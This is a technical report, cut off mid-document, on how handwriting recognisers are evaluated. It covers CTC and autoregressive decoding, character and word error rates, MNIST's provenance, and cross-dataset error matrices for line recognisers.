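# Cross-dataset and adversarial testing of handwriting recognition

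## How handwriting recognisers work and how they are scored

A handwriting recogniser is a model that converts handwriting into text that a computer can store and search. Archives use recognisers to transcribe manuscripts, companies use them to read forms, and tablets use them to turn pen strokes into typed notes. Developers usually score a recogniser on samples held back from the collection that supplied its training data. A recogniser can score well on those samples and still fail badly elsewhere, so researchers have devised other tests. They run the recogniser on a collection not used in its training, damage the images in controlled ways, or search for small changes to the writing that cause a misreading.

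### Three tasks

The simplest task is to classify an isolated character. The model takes an image of one digit or letter and picks one class from a fixed list, which has ten classes for digits. The score is the share of images it gets wrong. Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025) leave this task out of their survey of the field, *Handwritten Text Recognition*, because they regard it as ordinary image classification.

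Transcribing a line is harder because the number of characters and their starting positions are not given in advance. This task, including its extension to paragraphs and pages, is usually called handwritten text recognition (HTR).

In the third task, the input is a pen trajectory, which records the coordinates of the pen tip over time, often with pressure and tilt. Researchers call this online recognition, as opposed to offline recognition from images. A trajectory shows the order and direction of the strokes, which an image does not. Garrido-Munoz and colleagues point out that a trajectory can be drawn as an image, but cannot be recovered from one. A trajectory may hold one character or a whole sentence, so this task is defined by its type of input rather than the length of the text.

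### From a line image to text

Given an image x, a line recogniser looks for the text y with the highest probability P(y | x). Older systems first cleaned the image and straightened the slant, then cut words into pieces and matched these to letters, so a wrong cut caused errors in the later steps. Current systems learn the whole mapping from image to text at once.

*DRA-HTR* (Pathirage, Imbert and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical recent recogniser. It takes a grayscale image of a line of text, 160 pixels high. A stack of convolutional layers, which respond to small patterns such as edges and curves, turns the image into a grid of visual features. The model then keeps only the strongest response of each feature in each column. This removes the vertical dimension and leaves a left-to-right sequence of feature vectors, called frames. Three layers of a recurrent LSTM (long short-term memory)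 network process the frames in both directions, so that the description of each frame takes in its surroundings. A final layer converts each frame into scores for 87 output classes.

Collapsing the columns works only if no column contains letters from two lines of writing, so this design reads single lines. Reading a whole page requires either a step that first separates the lines or a different architecture.

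### CTC and autoregressive decoding

The frames outnumber the characters, and nobody has marked which frames belong to which letter. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced the standard remedy, known as CTC. It adds an extra output symbol, the blank, which stands for no character. A path consists of one symbol per frame. To turn a path into text, CTC merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With the blank written as a dash, "bbi-l-ll" becomes "bill". Without blanks, "bbiillll" becomes "bil", so a double letter needs a blank between its two copies.

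Many paths lead to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

P(y | x) = the sum, over all paths a that reduce to y, of p(a₁ | x) · p(a₂ | x) · … · p(aₙ | x)

Here n is the number of frames. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, calculates that 100 frames and a 50-character text without repeats allow around 10⁴⁰ paths. The sum is still quick to compute, because the algorithm merges paths that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame. The least computationally demanding way to read a new line is to pick the most probable symbol at each frame. This can miss the best text when that text's probability is spread over several paths, so many systems use a beam search, which tracks a few candidate texts along the line and keeps the best.

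An autoregressive decoder works differently. It writes one character at a time, and at each step it consults the image features and every character it has already written:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

The decoder receives the correct earlier characters during training but its own predictions in use, so a mistake near the start of a line can affect what follows. It stops when it produces an end marker. Most decoders of this kind are now Transformers, networks that use attention to weight parts of the image and the earlier text by their relevance at each step.

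The two formulas show why the autoregressive design learns more of the training language than CTC does. CTC treats each frame's symbol as independent of the others, given the image. In the autoregressive formula, every factor after the first depends on the earlier characters, so the decoder can lower its training error by learning which letters tend to follow which, whatever the ink looks like. If the last letter of "due" is smudged and could be an "e" or a "c", a decoder trained on English will lean towards "due" and will usually be right. In a list of surnames, the same tendency can make it misread "Duc" as "Due".

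Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024), in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, argue that training an autoregressive model, unlike training a CTC model, explicitly means training a language model. Hannun had made the same point about speech recognisers, and added that the independence assumption makes a CTC model less tied to one kind of text. Its user can also attach a separate language model and swap it when the material changes. Meyer, Guichard and colleagues (2026), in *N-gram Injection into Transformers for Dynamic Language Model Adaptation*, found that the error of autoregressive recognisers rises sharply when only the text changes, though they did not include a CTC model in the comparison.

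Tarride and Kermorvant (2024), in *Revisiting N-Gram Models*, provide an indirect comparison. They added an external n-gram model, which predicts the next character from the few before it, to a CTC recogniser, PyLaia, and an autoregressive one, DAN. If DAN has already learned the language's patterns, the n-gram model should help it less. On lines from RIMES, a collection of French letters, the share of wrong words fell from 14.7% to 10.9% for PyLaia but barely changed for DAN (10.7% to 10.8%). PyLaia also gained more on Norwegian letters, but the two models' relative gains were about equal on the English IAM collection. The models also differ in more than their decoders, so these results are only suggestive.

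A CTC model can also learn about language, so the difference between the designs is one of degree. Its LSTM layers see neighbouring letters in the image and can learn which shapes go together. Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018), in *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, found that an LSTM reader's character error rate was 2.4 points lower on natural text than on random strings, and that it used up to five characters of context. In speech recognition, Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, report that powerful modern encoders let CTC models learn a language model implicitly.

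CTC and Transformer decoders both remain in use. In *Rethinking Text Line Recognition Models* (2021), Diaz, Qin and colleagues got their best results from CTC with an added language model, and found CTC five to ten times faster than a Transformer decoder. In 2026, a CTC recogniser by Pathirage and colleagues achieved the best published results on four of their seven datasets.

### Character error rate and word error rate

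To score a transcription, one counts the fewest single-character edits that would turn it into the true text. An edit is an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. The character error rate (CER) is that count divided by the length of the true text, spaces included:

CER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / characters in the true text

The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to words. Suppose the true text is "the bill is due", which has 15 characters and 4 words, and the recogniser returns "the bull is duc". Correcting this takes two character substitutions, so the CER is 2/15, or 13.3%. Two of the four words are wrong, so the WER is 2/4, or 50%. WER is normally well above CER because a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. For a whole test set, Garrido-Munoz and colleagues divide the total number of edits by the total length of the true texts, so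 long lines count more than short ones.

CER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra characters, while the divisor, the true length, stays fixed. If the image shows only "due" and the output is "the bill is due", the correction takes 12 edits against a true length of 3, so the CER is 400%. A recogniser that returns nothing scores exactly 100%, since every true character is missing. A CTC model cannot output more characters than it has frames, but an autoregressive decoder may continue until it produces the end marker, unless its developer sets a limit. Tarride and Kermorvant saw DAN produce text that was not on the page in their Norwegian material.

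CERs from different studies may not measure the same thing, because the way a study treats characters can change the score without any change in the recogniser. To compare seven collections in five languages, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza reduced all the alphabets to a shared set of 94 symbols with a tool that strips accents, so a recogniser that reads "ü" as "u" is not penalised. Pathirage and colleagues dropped characters that occur 25 times or fewer. On full pages, CER also penalises correct words that come out in the wrong order.

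### What a held-out score assumes

Testing recognisers on samples held back from training dates back to the first shared handwriting dataset. Around 1960, Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs sent his scans of characters written by 50 people to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe trained on characters from 40 of the writers, tested on those from the other 10, and misread about 60% of the test characters. Hardt and Recht (2021), who describe this experiment in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, think it may have been the first to split data into training and test sets.

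A held-out score estimates the average error on new samples only if they come from the same distribution as the training data, which in practice means the same mix of writers, paper, scanners and subject matter. Dataset builders sometimes have to arrange this match. The US standards institute NIST had collected training digits from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and test digits from five hundred high school students. When other researchers built the MNIST benchmark from these digits, they mixed the two groups before dividing them into new training and test sets. This made the benchmark cleaner but removed a ready-made test of whether a model trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students'.

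Reusing a test set also makes its scores less reliable. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the worry that when researchers consult the same test set for years, their models come to fit its quirks. But even a fresh test set from the same source would not test the main assumption. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that because benchmarks represent the world incompletely, models are prone to errors on data from other sources and on inputs altered to mislead them.

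Testers have three ways to depart from the assumption that test and training images come from the same population. First, they can use a different dataset. This is closest to what an archive faces with a new collection, but the hands, language, paper and century all change at once, so the score alone doesn't show which change caused the errors. Second, they can damage the original test images with fixed operations such as blur or noise. The true text stays the same, so any rise in error comes from the damage. Mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors with those of a reference model, is a common summary of such tests. Third, they can search for a change to an image, below a stated size, that makes the model misread it. They can do this with or without access to the model's internal parameters.

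Testing on a different dataset or on damaged images estimates a recogniser's typical error under the shift the tester picked. Another archive or another kind of blur would give a different number. An adversarial search instead aims to find the worst error that a change within a set limit can cause on each image. It counts a harmful change in full even if that change would almost never arise by accident. The search can miss harmful changes, so the measured error is a lower bound on the true worst case. For these reasons, a model's rank on one kind of test may not hold on another.

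### The datasets that recur

Six collections come up often. Hardt and Recht give the sizes of the first two, and Pathirage and colleagues give the sizes of the three line collections.

- MNIST: 70,000 small grayscale images of single digits, 10,000 of them for testing; the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).
- USPS: 9,298 images of single digits from the US Postal Service, older and harder than MNIST, with some digits that people cannot read either.
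- IAM: modern English passages that several hundred volunteers copied out by hand, with 6,482 lines for training and 2,915 for testing in the usual split.
- Bentham: 11,473 lines from the papers of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, written in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.
- READ 2016: 10,550 lines of German records from Bozen, dated 1470 to 1805; some studies call it Bozen or ICFHR 2016.
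- Unipen: characters, words and longer texts in the form of pen trajectories, which companies and universities pooled in the 1990s.

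## Isolated digits and letters: new samples, new writers, new datasets

### The two groups of writers behind MNIST

In 1992 NIST and the US Census Bureau invited companies and universities to run their character readers on a common set of images, as Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) report in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*. Participants received a training disc with more than 300,000 handprinted characters and later a test disc with about 85,000. They could also train on their own data. Twenty-six organisations sent back results, and about half of the systems read over 95% of the test digits correctly. A person who tried the same digits got about 98.5% right.

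Most participants remarked that the test characters seemed different from the training characters and harder to read. The training characters came from the 2,100 of 3,400 permanent census field workers who had filled in a form and returned it to their employer. High school students wrote the test characters on forms they completed as a short exercise during class, and they presumably had less reason to write neatly.

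*Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases* (Grother, 1993) measured how much this mattered, using one simple classifier throughout. The classifier compares a new character with stored examples and gives the closest ones the most weight. Grother trained it on characters from about 450 writers in one group, then tested it on characters by other people, either from the same group or from the other one. The table gives the percentage of characters it misread.

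| Trained on | Tested on | Digits | Capitals | Lower-case letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census workers | Census workers | 1.7 | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Census workers | Students | 6.8 | 19.4 | 23.5 |
| Students | Students | 3.8 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Students | Census workers | 3.5 | 19.3 | 25.9 |

For digits, training on census workers' writing and testing on students' quadrupled the error, but training on students' writing worked about equally well for both groups. Grother concluded that the student digits were more varied and included most of the shapes that the census workers used. The European crossed seven, for example, was far more common among the students. For letters, training on either group and testing on the other raised the error, so neither group's letters included the full range of the other's.

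Grother warned that the evidence did not establish that the digit result came from adults writing more carefully than teenagers. NIST had used different software to cut the two sets of forms into single characters. Each set of 500 forms could have yielded 65,000 digits. The older program extracted 53,449 from the census forms, and the newer one extracted 58,646 from the students' forms. The older program failed mainly where characters touched, so the census set may look clean partly because the program left out the messiest digits. A rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large. If the newer program had recovered another 5,197 census digits, to equal the student total, and the classifier had misread a quarter of them, the census workers' error on their own group would have matched the students' 3.8%.

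Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, trace how Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges mixed digits written by students and census workers to make MNIST. They put digits from half of the 500 students in the training set and digits from the other half in the test set, and filled the rest of each set with digits by census workers. No writer appears in both sets, which is called a writer-independent split. A model that does well on MNIST can therefore read digits by new writers, provided they come from the same two populations.

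### New samples from the same source

The makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt them. They worked from only a short published description of the image processing, which left out many details, and some knowledge of the old software. They wrote a program that followed the description, then paired each image it produced with the most similar official training image. They examined the worst matches, corrected the program and repeated the process.

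They tuned the program on training images only, so the official test images could serve as a check. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, misread 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the rebuilt copies, so the rebuilding did not visibly hurt accuracy. The network misread 1.08% of the 50,000 recovered digits.

The other models also did slightly worse on the recovered digits. The error rate of VGG-11, a more modern convolutional network, rose from 0.37% to 0.53%, and that of the model that did best on both the official test set and the recovered digits rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. The ranking barely changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18, another modern network, swapped places, but their error rates on the official test set had differed by only 0.04 percentage points.

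Yadav and Bottou attribute the rise to 25 years of researchers choosing models by their results on the same 10,000 images. Reuse may not account for all of it. The official test set is not a random draw from the 60,000, since its census half comes from just 48 people, whose digits are very clean. The error of a nearest-neighbour classifier also rose, from 2.95% to 3.19%, nearly the same rise in percentage points as LeNet-5's. Such a classifier has almost nothing to overfit except the number of neighbours it uses, and the best number was the same on both sets. The rise is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the recovered digits were slightly harder.

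Whatever the cause, the drop in accuracy on the recovered digits is small. No model in the later study lost as much as half a percentage point, whereas Grother's classifier lost five points when tested on students' digits instead of census workers'. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a change in the data is far more dangerous than overuse of a well-matched test set.

They also explain why a heavily reused test set can still rank models correctly. Suppose classifier A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and classifier B misreads 170. After 50 experiments on the same test set, a cautious 95% range for A's true error is 2% plus or minus 0.5 points, which is too wide to separate it from B's 1.7%. But the two classifiers read the same digits, and both misread most of the hard ones. The comparison depends only on the digits that one misreads and the other reads correctly. If A alone misreads 40 digits and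 B alone misreads 10, the difference would be statistically significant even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons.

### Gains of a few images

The same reasoning gives a quick test for a claimed improvement. Let a be the number of images that only the old model gets wrong, and b the number that only the new model gets wrong. By Yadav and Bottou's rule, the new model is better with 95% confidence when

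a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b)

Nouri (2026), in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, trained two networks on EMNIST Letters, a set of handwritten letters in MNIST's format. The networks differed only in one added penalty, which pushes apart pairs of letters that an earlier model had often confused. Accuracy on the official test set was 95.6346% without the penalty and 95.6731% with it, a gain of 0.0385 percentage points, or eight of the 20,800 test images.

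The new network corrected 124 of the old one's errors and made 116 new ones, which leaves the difference of eight. With 240 disagreements, the rule requires a lead of about 26. Nouri's own test gives a probability of 0.65 that a gap at least this large would arise if the two networks were equally good, and Nouri does not claim that the new network is better.

Training begins from random numbers set by a value called the seed, and the same recipe produces a different network with each seed. The paired test compares two particular networks, so even a large enough lead does not show that the recipe behind the winner would win again. Nouri, who used a single seed, warns that a difference of a few hundredths of a point may be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Only repeated training with several seeds can show whether one recipe is consistently better.

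Better training may also never remove some errors on EMNIST Letters. Confusions between I and L made up 344 of the old network's 908 mistakes. The dataset gives the capital and lower-case forms of each letter the same label, and many people write both a capital I and a lower-case l as a single vertical stroke. No model can reliably tell letters written this way apart from the image alone.

### Whole numbers by one writer

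Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction also restored the record of who wrote each digit. Wagstaff (2025) used this record in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* to assemble multi-digit numbers, each from a single writer's digits, as on an envelope or a cheque. One test set contains 10,000 US ZIP Codes, all from writers who supplied no digits to the MNIST training set.

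A convolutional network trained on MNIST misread 0.83% of single digits in the usual test and 2.99% of ZIP Codes. About half of the wrong answers were real ZIP Codes for other places, so a check against the official list would not have caught them.

A five-digit code is harder than a single digit because one mistake spoils it. If every digit had the same independent chance of error, though, the network should have done worse than it did:

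1 − (1 − 0.0083)⁵ ≈ 4.1%

Wagstaff suggests that the mix of digits helped, since ZIP Codes contain few eights and nines. The mix of writers probably also helped. Students wrote half of the MNIST test digits, but MNIST had already used all 500 students in NIST's collection, so the writers Wagstaff added were all census employees. If half of them joined the test pool, students make up only about one in seven of its writers. Errors may also cluster among people with poor handwriting, and a code with two misread digits still counts as only one misread code. A test that adds many new writers can therefore be easier, per digit, than the original.

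Wagstaff also compared errors by region. The convolutional network was the best classifier nationally, but for ZIP codes beginning with 82, in Colorado and Wyoming, its error rate was five percentage points higher than that of a support vector machine, an older method. Regional differences are worth checking before a postal service picks a model, but this one is weak evidence about these two models. The test spreads 10,000 codes over nearly a hundred such regions, so a five-point difference in a typical region is only about five codes.

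### Digits from Swedish church records

In the tests so far, every digit came from an American form of the late twentieth century. In 2019, Huseyin Kusetogullari and colleagues at the Blekinge Institute of Technology released ARDIS, a dataset of digits from 15,000 Swedish church records that various priests wrote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It has 7,600 single digits, 6,600 for training and 1,000 for testing. A companion dataset, CArDIS, covers letters.

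The group trained a convolutional network on MNIST and tested it on ARDIS, where it classified 58.80% of the digits correctly. After training on USPS, a dataset of postal digits, it classified 35.44% correctly. Random guessing would score about 10%. Both tests were zero-shot, meaning the network received no ARDIS samples before the test.

The fall from over 99% on MNIST is too large for seed noise or test-set reuse to explain. The cause is harder to identify, because both the handwriting and the image processing differ from MNIST's. The priests learned to write in another country and, many of them, in another century, and some of their digits surely look unlike anything an American census worker produced. The group published the digits in three forms: with the noise of the original page, with a clean background, and as 28-by-28-pixel images in MNIST's format.

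Images with the same pixel dimensions can still differ in how the digit is scaled and positioned. An MNIST digit fits a box of 20 by 20 pixels within the 28 by 28 frame, with its centre of mass near the middle, while a digit from another source can be half that size or sit in a corner. The gap between the MNIST and USPS results is also hard to interpret. MNIST may resemble the Swedish digits more closely than USPS does, or training on it may have worked better because it has 60,000 training images, while USPS has fewer than 10,000 images in total.

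Later work on cross-dataset digits mostly tries to close such gaps. In *Scaling Unsupervised Multi-Source Federated Domain Adaptation through Group-Wise Discrepancy Minimization*, Reichart, Baykara and colleagues (2025) study domain adaptation, which here means adjusting a model to a target dataset using unlabelled images from it. Their benchmark, Digit-18, has 18 collections of digits that count as separate domains. They made these by altering existing datasets with new backgrounds, changes of scale and stacked colour channels. They describe the resulting shifts as substantial, but these alterations do not change who wrote the digits. A method could therefore do well on Digit-18 by learning to undo changes of scale and background, and still struggle with an unfamiliar way of writing a seven.

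### EMNIST models on exam forms

In 1992 the conference organisers gave prospective buyers one recommendation, to test any system thoroughly on their own data. Grabowski (2023), in *Intelligent Character Recognition of Handwritten Forms with Deep Neural Networks*, took a similar approach with letters and traced many of the failures to their causes.

Grabowski trained a network on EMNIST Balanced, a version of EMNIST with 47 classes of digits and letters, and tested it on answers from a real exam, in which students wrote a capital letter for each question in a printed table. EMNIST is a reworking of NIST's full collection, which NIST puts at 810,000 character images from 3,600 writers. The network correctly classified 89.02% of EMNIST's own test characters and 44.46% of the letters cut from the cells of the exam table.

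Most of the gap came from the size of the letters in the images rather than from differences in handwriting between the German exam students and the people in NIST's collection. Grabowski compared the two sets of images and noticed that few students had filled their cells, so the exam letters were smaller in the frame than EMNIST letters. Grabowski shrank the training letters by varying amounts, up to a factor of three, and trained again. Accuracy on the exam rose to 81.93%, which closed about five-sixths of the gap without any new handwriting samples. The true share may be a little lower, since Grabowski chose this remedy after looking at the same exam letters used for the test.

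Grabowski then replaced the fixed cell positions with a detector that found nearly every letter on the page and cropped tightly around each one. The letters were now the right size, but the network read only 1,733 of 2,634 correctly, or about 66%. The crops contained more of the table's printed border lines, which do not occur in EMNIST. The detector also found answers that students had written above or below the table, so this figure covers a slightly different set of letters from the earlier one, but the border lines still had an obvious effect.

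Grabowski then built training images that looked like the exam. A program pasted EMNIST letters into scans of empty tables at random positions and sizes, with slight rotation and thinner strokes. A single network learned to both find and read the letters, and accuracy on all 2,646 answers rose to 84.46%.

Some of the remaining errors came from a real difference in handwriting: some students wrote F like a T with an extra bar across the middle, a shape that EMNIST lacks. Other students crossed out answers, and the network, which had not been trained on crossed-out letters, classified them anyway, sometimes with high confidence. The rest of the errors came from the labels. The network often misclassified the letter O as a zero, although the exam had no zeros among its answers, and it confused I with L for the reason already given for EMNIST Letters.

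Grabowski removed the digits and lower-case letters from the training data, added 240 new samples of the unusual F and 250 crossed-out letters, and reached 88.28%. These changes were made at the same time, so the effect of the new letter shapes can't be isolated, but together the changes added less than four percentage points, while changing the letter size alone had added more than 37.

### Telling handwriting from preparation

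Very small differences in how images are prepared can affect a score. Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error in MNIST that leaves the average digit half a pixel away from the centre of its image. When they trained on correctly centred digits, performance on the official test set was substantially worse. A cross-dataset score doesn't separate the effect of such a shift from the effect of different handwriting.

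Mismatches in size and position are the easiest to rule out. The tester can put the target dataset's original scans through the same steps as the training data. For MNIST this means scaling each digit to fit the 20-pixel box and placing its centre of mass where MNIST places it, including the rounding error. Yadav and Bottou have published code that comes very close to the original process. ARDIS would suit this experiment well, because its digits are available both before and after cleaning. If an MNIST-trained network did much better on ARDIS digits prepared this way than on the ready-made ones, a large part of the fall to 58.80% would come from how the images were prepared rather than from the Swedish priests' handwriting.

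The experiment also works in reverse. One can shrink or shift the source dataset's own test digits until they match the target's average size and position, then measure how far accuracy falls. Any fall must come from the alteration, because the writers and labels stay the same. It is best to test each change alone and then all of them together, since a network may correctly classify small digits and off-centre digits but not digits that are both.

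Polarity is easy to check. Scans show dark ink on light paper, whereas MNIST stores ink as high values on a background of zeros. If someone forgets to invert one of the datasets, the score reflects a programming mistake. Comparing the average brightness of the outermost pixels in the two datasets will reveal it. Resolution is harder to match, because processing cannot restore detail that a coarse scan never captured. A fair comparison requires reducing the sharper dataset to the resolution of the coarser one and retraining the network.

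Stroke width is hard to attribute because it depends on both the writing and the digitization. A broad nib makes thick strokes, but so does a badly chosen threshold when software converts a grey scan to black and white. Thinning or thickening the strokes can show that width affects the model's output, but you need the original page to tell whether the pen or the digitization was responsible.

The same holds for the way software cuts characters out of a form. Grother's remedy for the two NIST groups was to cut the characters out of the census forms again with the newer program, check the results by hand and repeat the comparison. If the students' digits still proved harder, there would be a much stronger case that the difference came from the writers.

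Even with the preparation matched, a network may score poorly on a target dataset because the digits are illegible or the labels are wrong, rather than because the handwriting is unfamiliar. Training the same network on the target's own training set and testing it again shows how readable the digits are to a model trained on similar ones. A human reader's score, like the 98.5% from 1992, gives a second check. If both scores are high and the network trained on another dataset still does poorly, unfamiliar shapes are the most likely cause. Grother's design, with training and testing in both directions, can then show whether one dataset contains a wider range of shapes or each has some that the other lacks.

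All of these corrections require the tester to look at the target data, and each look makes the test a little less independent. Grabowski's forms came from 49 exams. Setting aside a dozen of those exams until the end would have shown how well the chosen corrections worked for students whose letters were not used to choose them.

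## Lines of text: training on one collection and testing on another

Researchers test line recognisers across collections by extending Grother's comparison between census workers and students to more datasets. They train one model on each dataset, score every model on every test set, and arrange the error rates in a matrix. In their survey, Garrido-Munoz and colleagues argue that future benchmarks should prioritise these out-of-distribution tests, because falling error rates often reflect overfitting to the test sets of collections such as IAM and RIMES.

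### How to read an error matrix

Each row of the matrix is a source dataset, and each column is a target dataset. E(s, t) is the CER on target t of a model trained on source s. The diagonal cells, where s and t are the same, hold the in-distribution error, and the other cells hold zero-shot results. Seven datasets give 7 diagonal cells and 42 off-diagonal ones.

Each column shows results on the same test lines for models trained on different collections, so the lowest error marks the training collection that suits those lines best. Each row shows how one model performs across the test collections. As with digits, a low error in a column's diagonal cell means that illegible ink or erratic transcriptions cannot explain a high error elsewhere in that column.

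There are two common ways to average the off-diagonal cells, and they give very different numbers:

all-pairs mean = the sum of E(s, t) over all pairs with s ≠ t, divided by the number of pairs

best-source mean = the smallest E(s, t) with s ≠ t for each target t, averaged over the targets

The best-source mean is a favourable case because it applies to an archive that has six models to choose from and knows which one will do best. The archive would normally need transcriptions of its own collection to know that, and in a zero-shot test it has none.

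### One recogniser on seven collections

In November 2026, Pathirage and colleagues published a matrix for the CTC recogniser described at the start of this report, a convolutional recurrent network (CRNN). They used seven datasets in four languages: IAM, Bentham, READ 2016, two Norwegian books and two Swedish ones. The Norwegian books, numbered 72702 and 331861, come from a collection of letters and diaries of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Swedish books are BK 1, from the papers of the national mining board for 1718–1727, and GBG 2, from the Gothenburg police records of 1869. The split of these four books into training and test pages comes from *Generalization of Text Line Segmentation for HTR in Historical Documents* (Pathirage, Corbillé and colleagues, 2026).

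The table gives the CER in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | IAM | Bentham | READ 2016 | Norw. 72702 | Norw. 331861 | Swed. BK 1 | Swed. GBG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | 3.83 | 13.23 | 77.48 | 36.99 | 55.35 | 62.39 | 55.96 |
| Bentham | 29.23 | 2.12 | 74.09 | 33.17 | 59.48 | 61.01 | 49.88 |
| READ 2016 | 82.95 | 69.35 | 3.55 | 61.70 | 70.65 | 60.57 | 75.58 |
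| Norw. 72702 | 64.60 | 33.54 | 71.61 | 1.54 | 36.78 | 50.00 | 44.08 |
| Norw. 331861 | 73.69 | 48.24 | 75.90 | 17.56 | 3.65 | 57.18 | 49.77 |
| Swed. BK 1 | 58.56 | 38.06 | 63.97 | 42.04 | 59.90 | 3.55 | 49.83 |
| Swed. GBG 2 | 75.03 | 36.91 | 74.44 | 32.32 | 53.03 | 48.20 | 2.58 |

The error rate averages 3.0% when a model is tested on the collection it was trained on, and 54.4% across the 42 pairings of different collections. Pathirage and colleagues write that only two cross-dataset results fall below 30%, but their table has three: IAM to Bentham, Norwegian 331861 to 72702, and Bentham to IAM at 29.23%.

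In all three cases the source and target share a language. The six same-language cells average 32.5%, against 58.0% for the other 36. Even with a shared language, a model trained on either of the two Swedish volumes gets about half the characters in the other wrong. The volumes are about 150 years apart, so their handwriting, spelling and subject matter all differ.

The matrix is far from symmetric. Training on IAM and testing on Bentham gives an error rate of 13.23%, but the reverse gives 29.23%. Most of the asymmetry seems to arise because Bentham is easier for models trained on other datasets to read. Models trained on the other five datasets average 45.2% on Bentham and 71.0% on IAM. IAM's hundreds of writers do not seem to make it a better training set than the papers of one philosopher. On the same five datasets, the model trained on Bentham averages 55.5% and the one trained on IAM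 57.6%.

The Norwegian books show the same pattern. Training on book 331861 and testing on book 72702 gives an error of 17.56%, while the reverse gives 36.78%. On the remaining five datasets, however, training on 331861 gives a higher error than training on 72702 (61.0% against 52.8%), so the first difference arises because 72702 is easier to recognize.

It is less clear why IAM is so hard. Its many writers may be part of the reason, since a model that reads one person's handwriting well may not read another's. Image preparation may also contribute, because Pathirage and colleagues kept IAM's original line images, which have a clean white background, but cut the lines of every other dataset out of the page along polygons.

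Repeated runs help to separate such patterns from chance. The standard deviation over the three runs averages 1.2 points across the off-diagonal cells, so gaps of 16 and 19 points are too large to be explained by variation between runs, though smaller ones may not be. On IAM, the model trained on GBG 2 scores 75.03% and the one trained on Norwegian 331861 scores 73.69%, but their standard deviations are 4.32 and 3.25 points, so these scores don't establish which model is better. Repeated runs also don't capture all of the uncertainty, because every run uses the same test pages. GBG 2 has only 19 of them, and other pages from the same volume would give somewhat different results.

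### Eight recognisers and 336 cases

A matrix for a single recogniser does not show whether another design would generalise better. In a study presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza trained each of eight recognisers on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six, which gives 42 training and test pairs per recogniser and 336 cases in all. The datasets are IAM, RIMES, Bentham, READ 2016, Saint-Gall (a Latin manuscript tradition of the ninth to twelfth centuries), Rodrigo (a Spanish manuscript of 1545) and a small set of George Washington's papers from 1755.

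They trained every model from scratch on one source, for up to 500 passes through the data. They randomly altered the training images with small rotations, distortions, blur, and thicker or thinner strokes.

The table gives average CERs in per cent. The first two are as published, and the last column is the all-pairs mean, calculated from the full matrices in the paper's supplement.

| Recogniser | Decoding | Parameters (millions) | Own test set | Best other source | All other sources |
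|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAN | CTC | 2.7 | 6.7 | 37.4 | 62.5 |
| CRNN | CTC | 9.6 | 5.3 | 38.5 | 61.9 |
| HTR-VT | CTC | 53.5 | 7.5 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| C-SAN | CTC | 1.7 | 9.7 | 44.8 | 65.3 |
| VLT | Autoregressive | 5.6 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 68.8 |
| LT | Autoregressive | 7.7 | 6.5 | 45.1 | 69.5 |
| Kang | Autoregressive | 90 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 74.8 |
| Michael | Autoregressive | 5 | 7.2 | 53.9 | 77.8 |

Average error rises from 5.3–9.7% on a model's own collection to 37.4–53.9% on others, and the second range is the favourable case. The mean over all 336 cells is about 68%, which may be too low. Character error rate (CER) has no upper limit, but 23 cells are exactly 100.0% and none is higher, which suggests that scores were capped at 100%.

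Of the 336 cross-dataset results in Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza's study, the lowest character error rate is 21.3%, for VAN trained on IAM and tested on RIMES. The word error rate for the same test is 66.9%, or about two errors for every three words.

These averages look better than the newer matrix's 54.4% only because they use the best source. The CRNN of Pathirage and colleagues scores 36.2% by that measure, close to the 38.5% of the CRNN in the earlier study. The two score 54.4% and 61.9% when averaged over all pairs. The datasets overlap only in part, so neither comparison shows whether there has been progress.

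IAM, Bentham and READ 2016 appear in both studies. On five of the six pairs among them, the two CRNNs differ by roughly 5 to 9 points. On the sixth, IAM to Bentham, the earlier CRNN scored 25.3%, nearly twice the later one's 13.23%, so a single cell is weak evidence of how well CRNNs generalise. The broad pattern still holds, with READ 2016 the hardest target in both matrices. No model trained on one other collection gets below 63% on it, and leaving it out would lower VAN's best-source mean from 37.4% to 31.1%.

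IAM was the best source in 33 of the 48 cases where it was available. An archive that always chose IAM would have lost little. On the six other datasets, the CRNN trained on IAM has an average error of 42.3%, against 39.1% with the best source for each. The number of writers cannot fully explain IAM's advantage, because RIMES has about twice as many and is a clearly worse source for the same CRNN. Two of the six other datasets are in English, which favours IAM.

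### Models that failed to learn their own source

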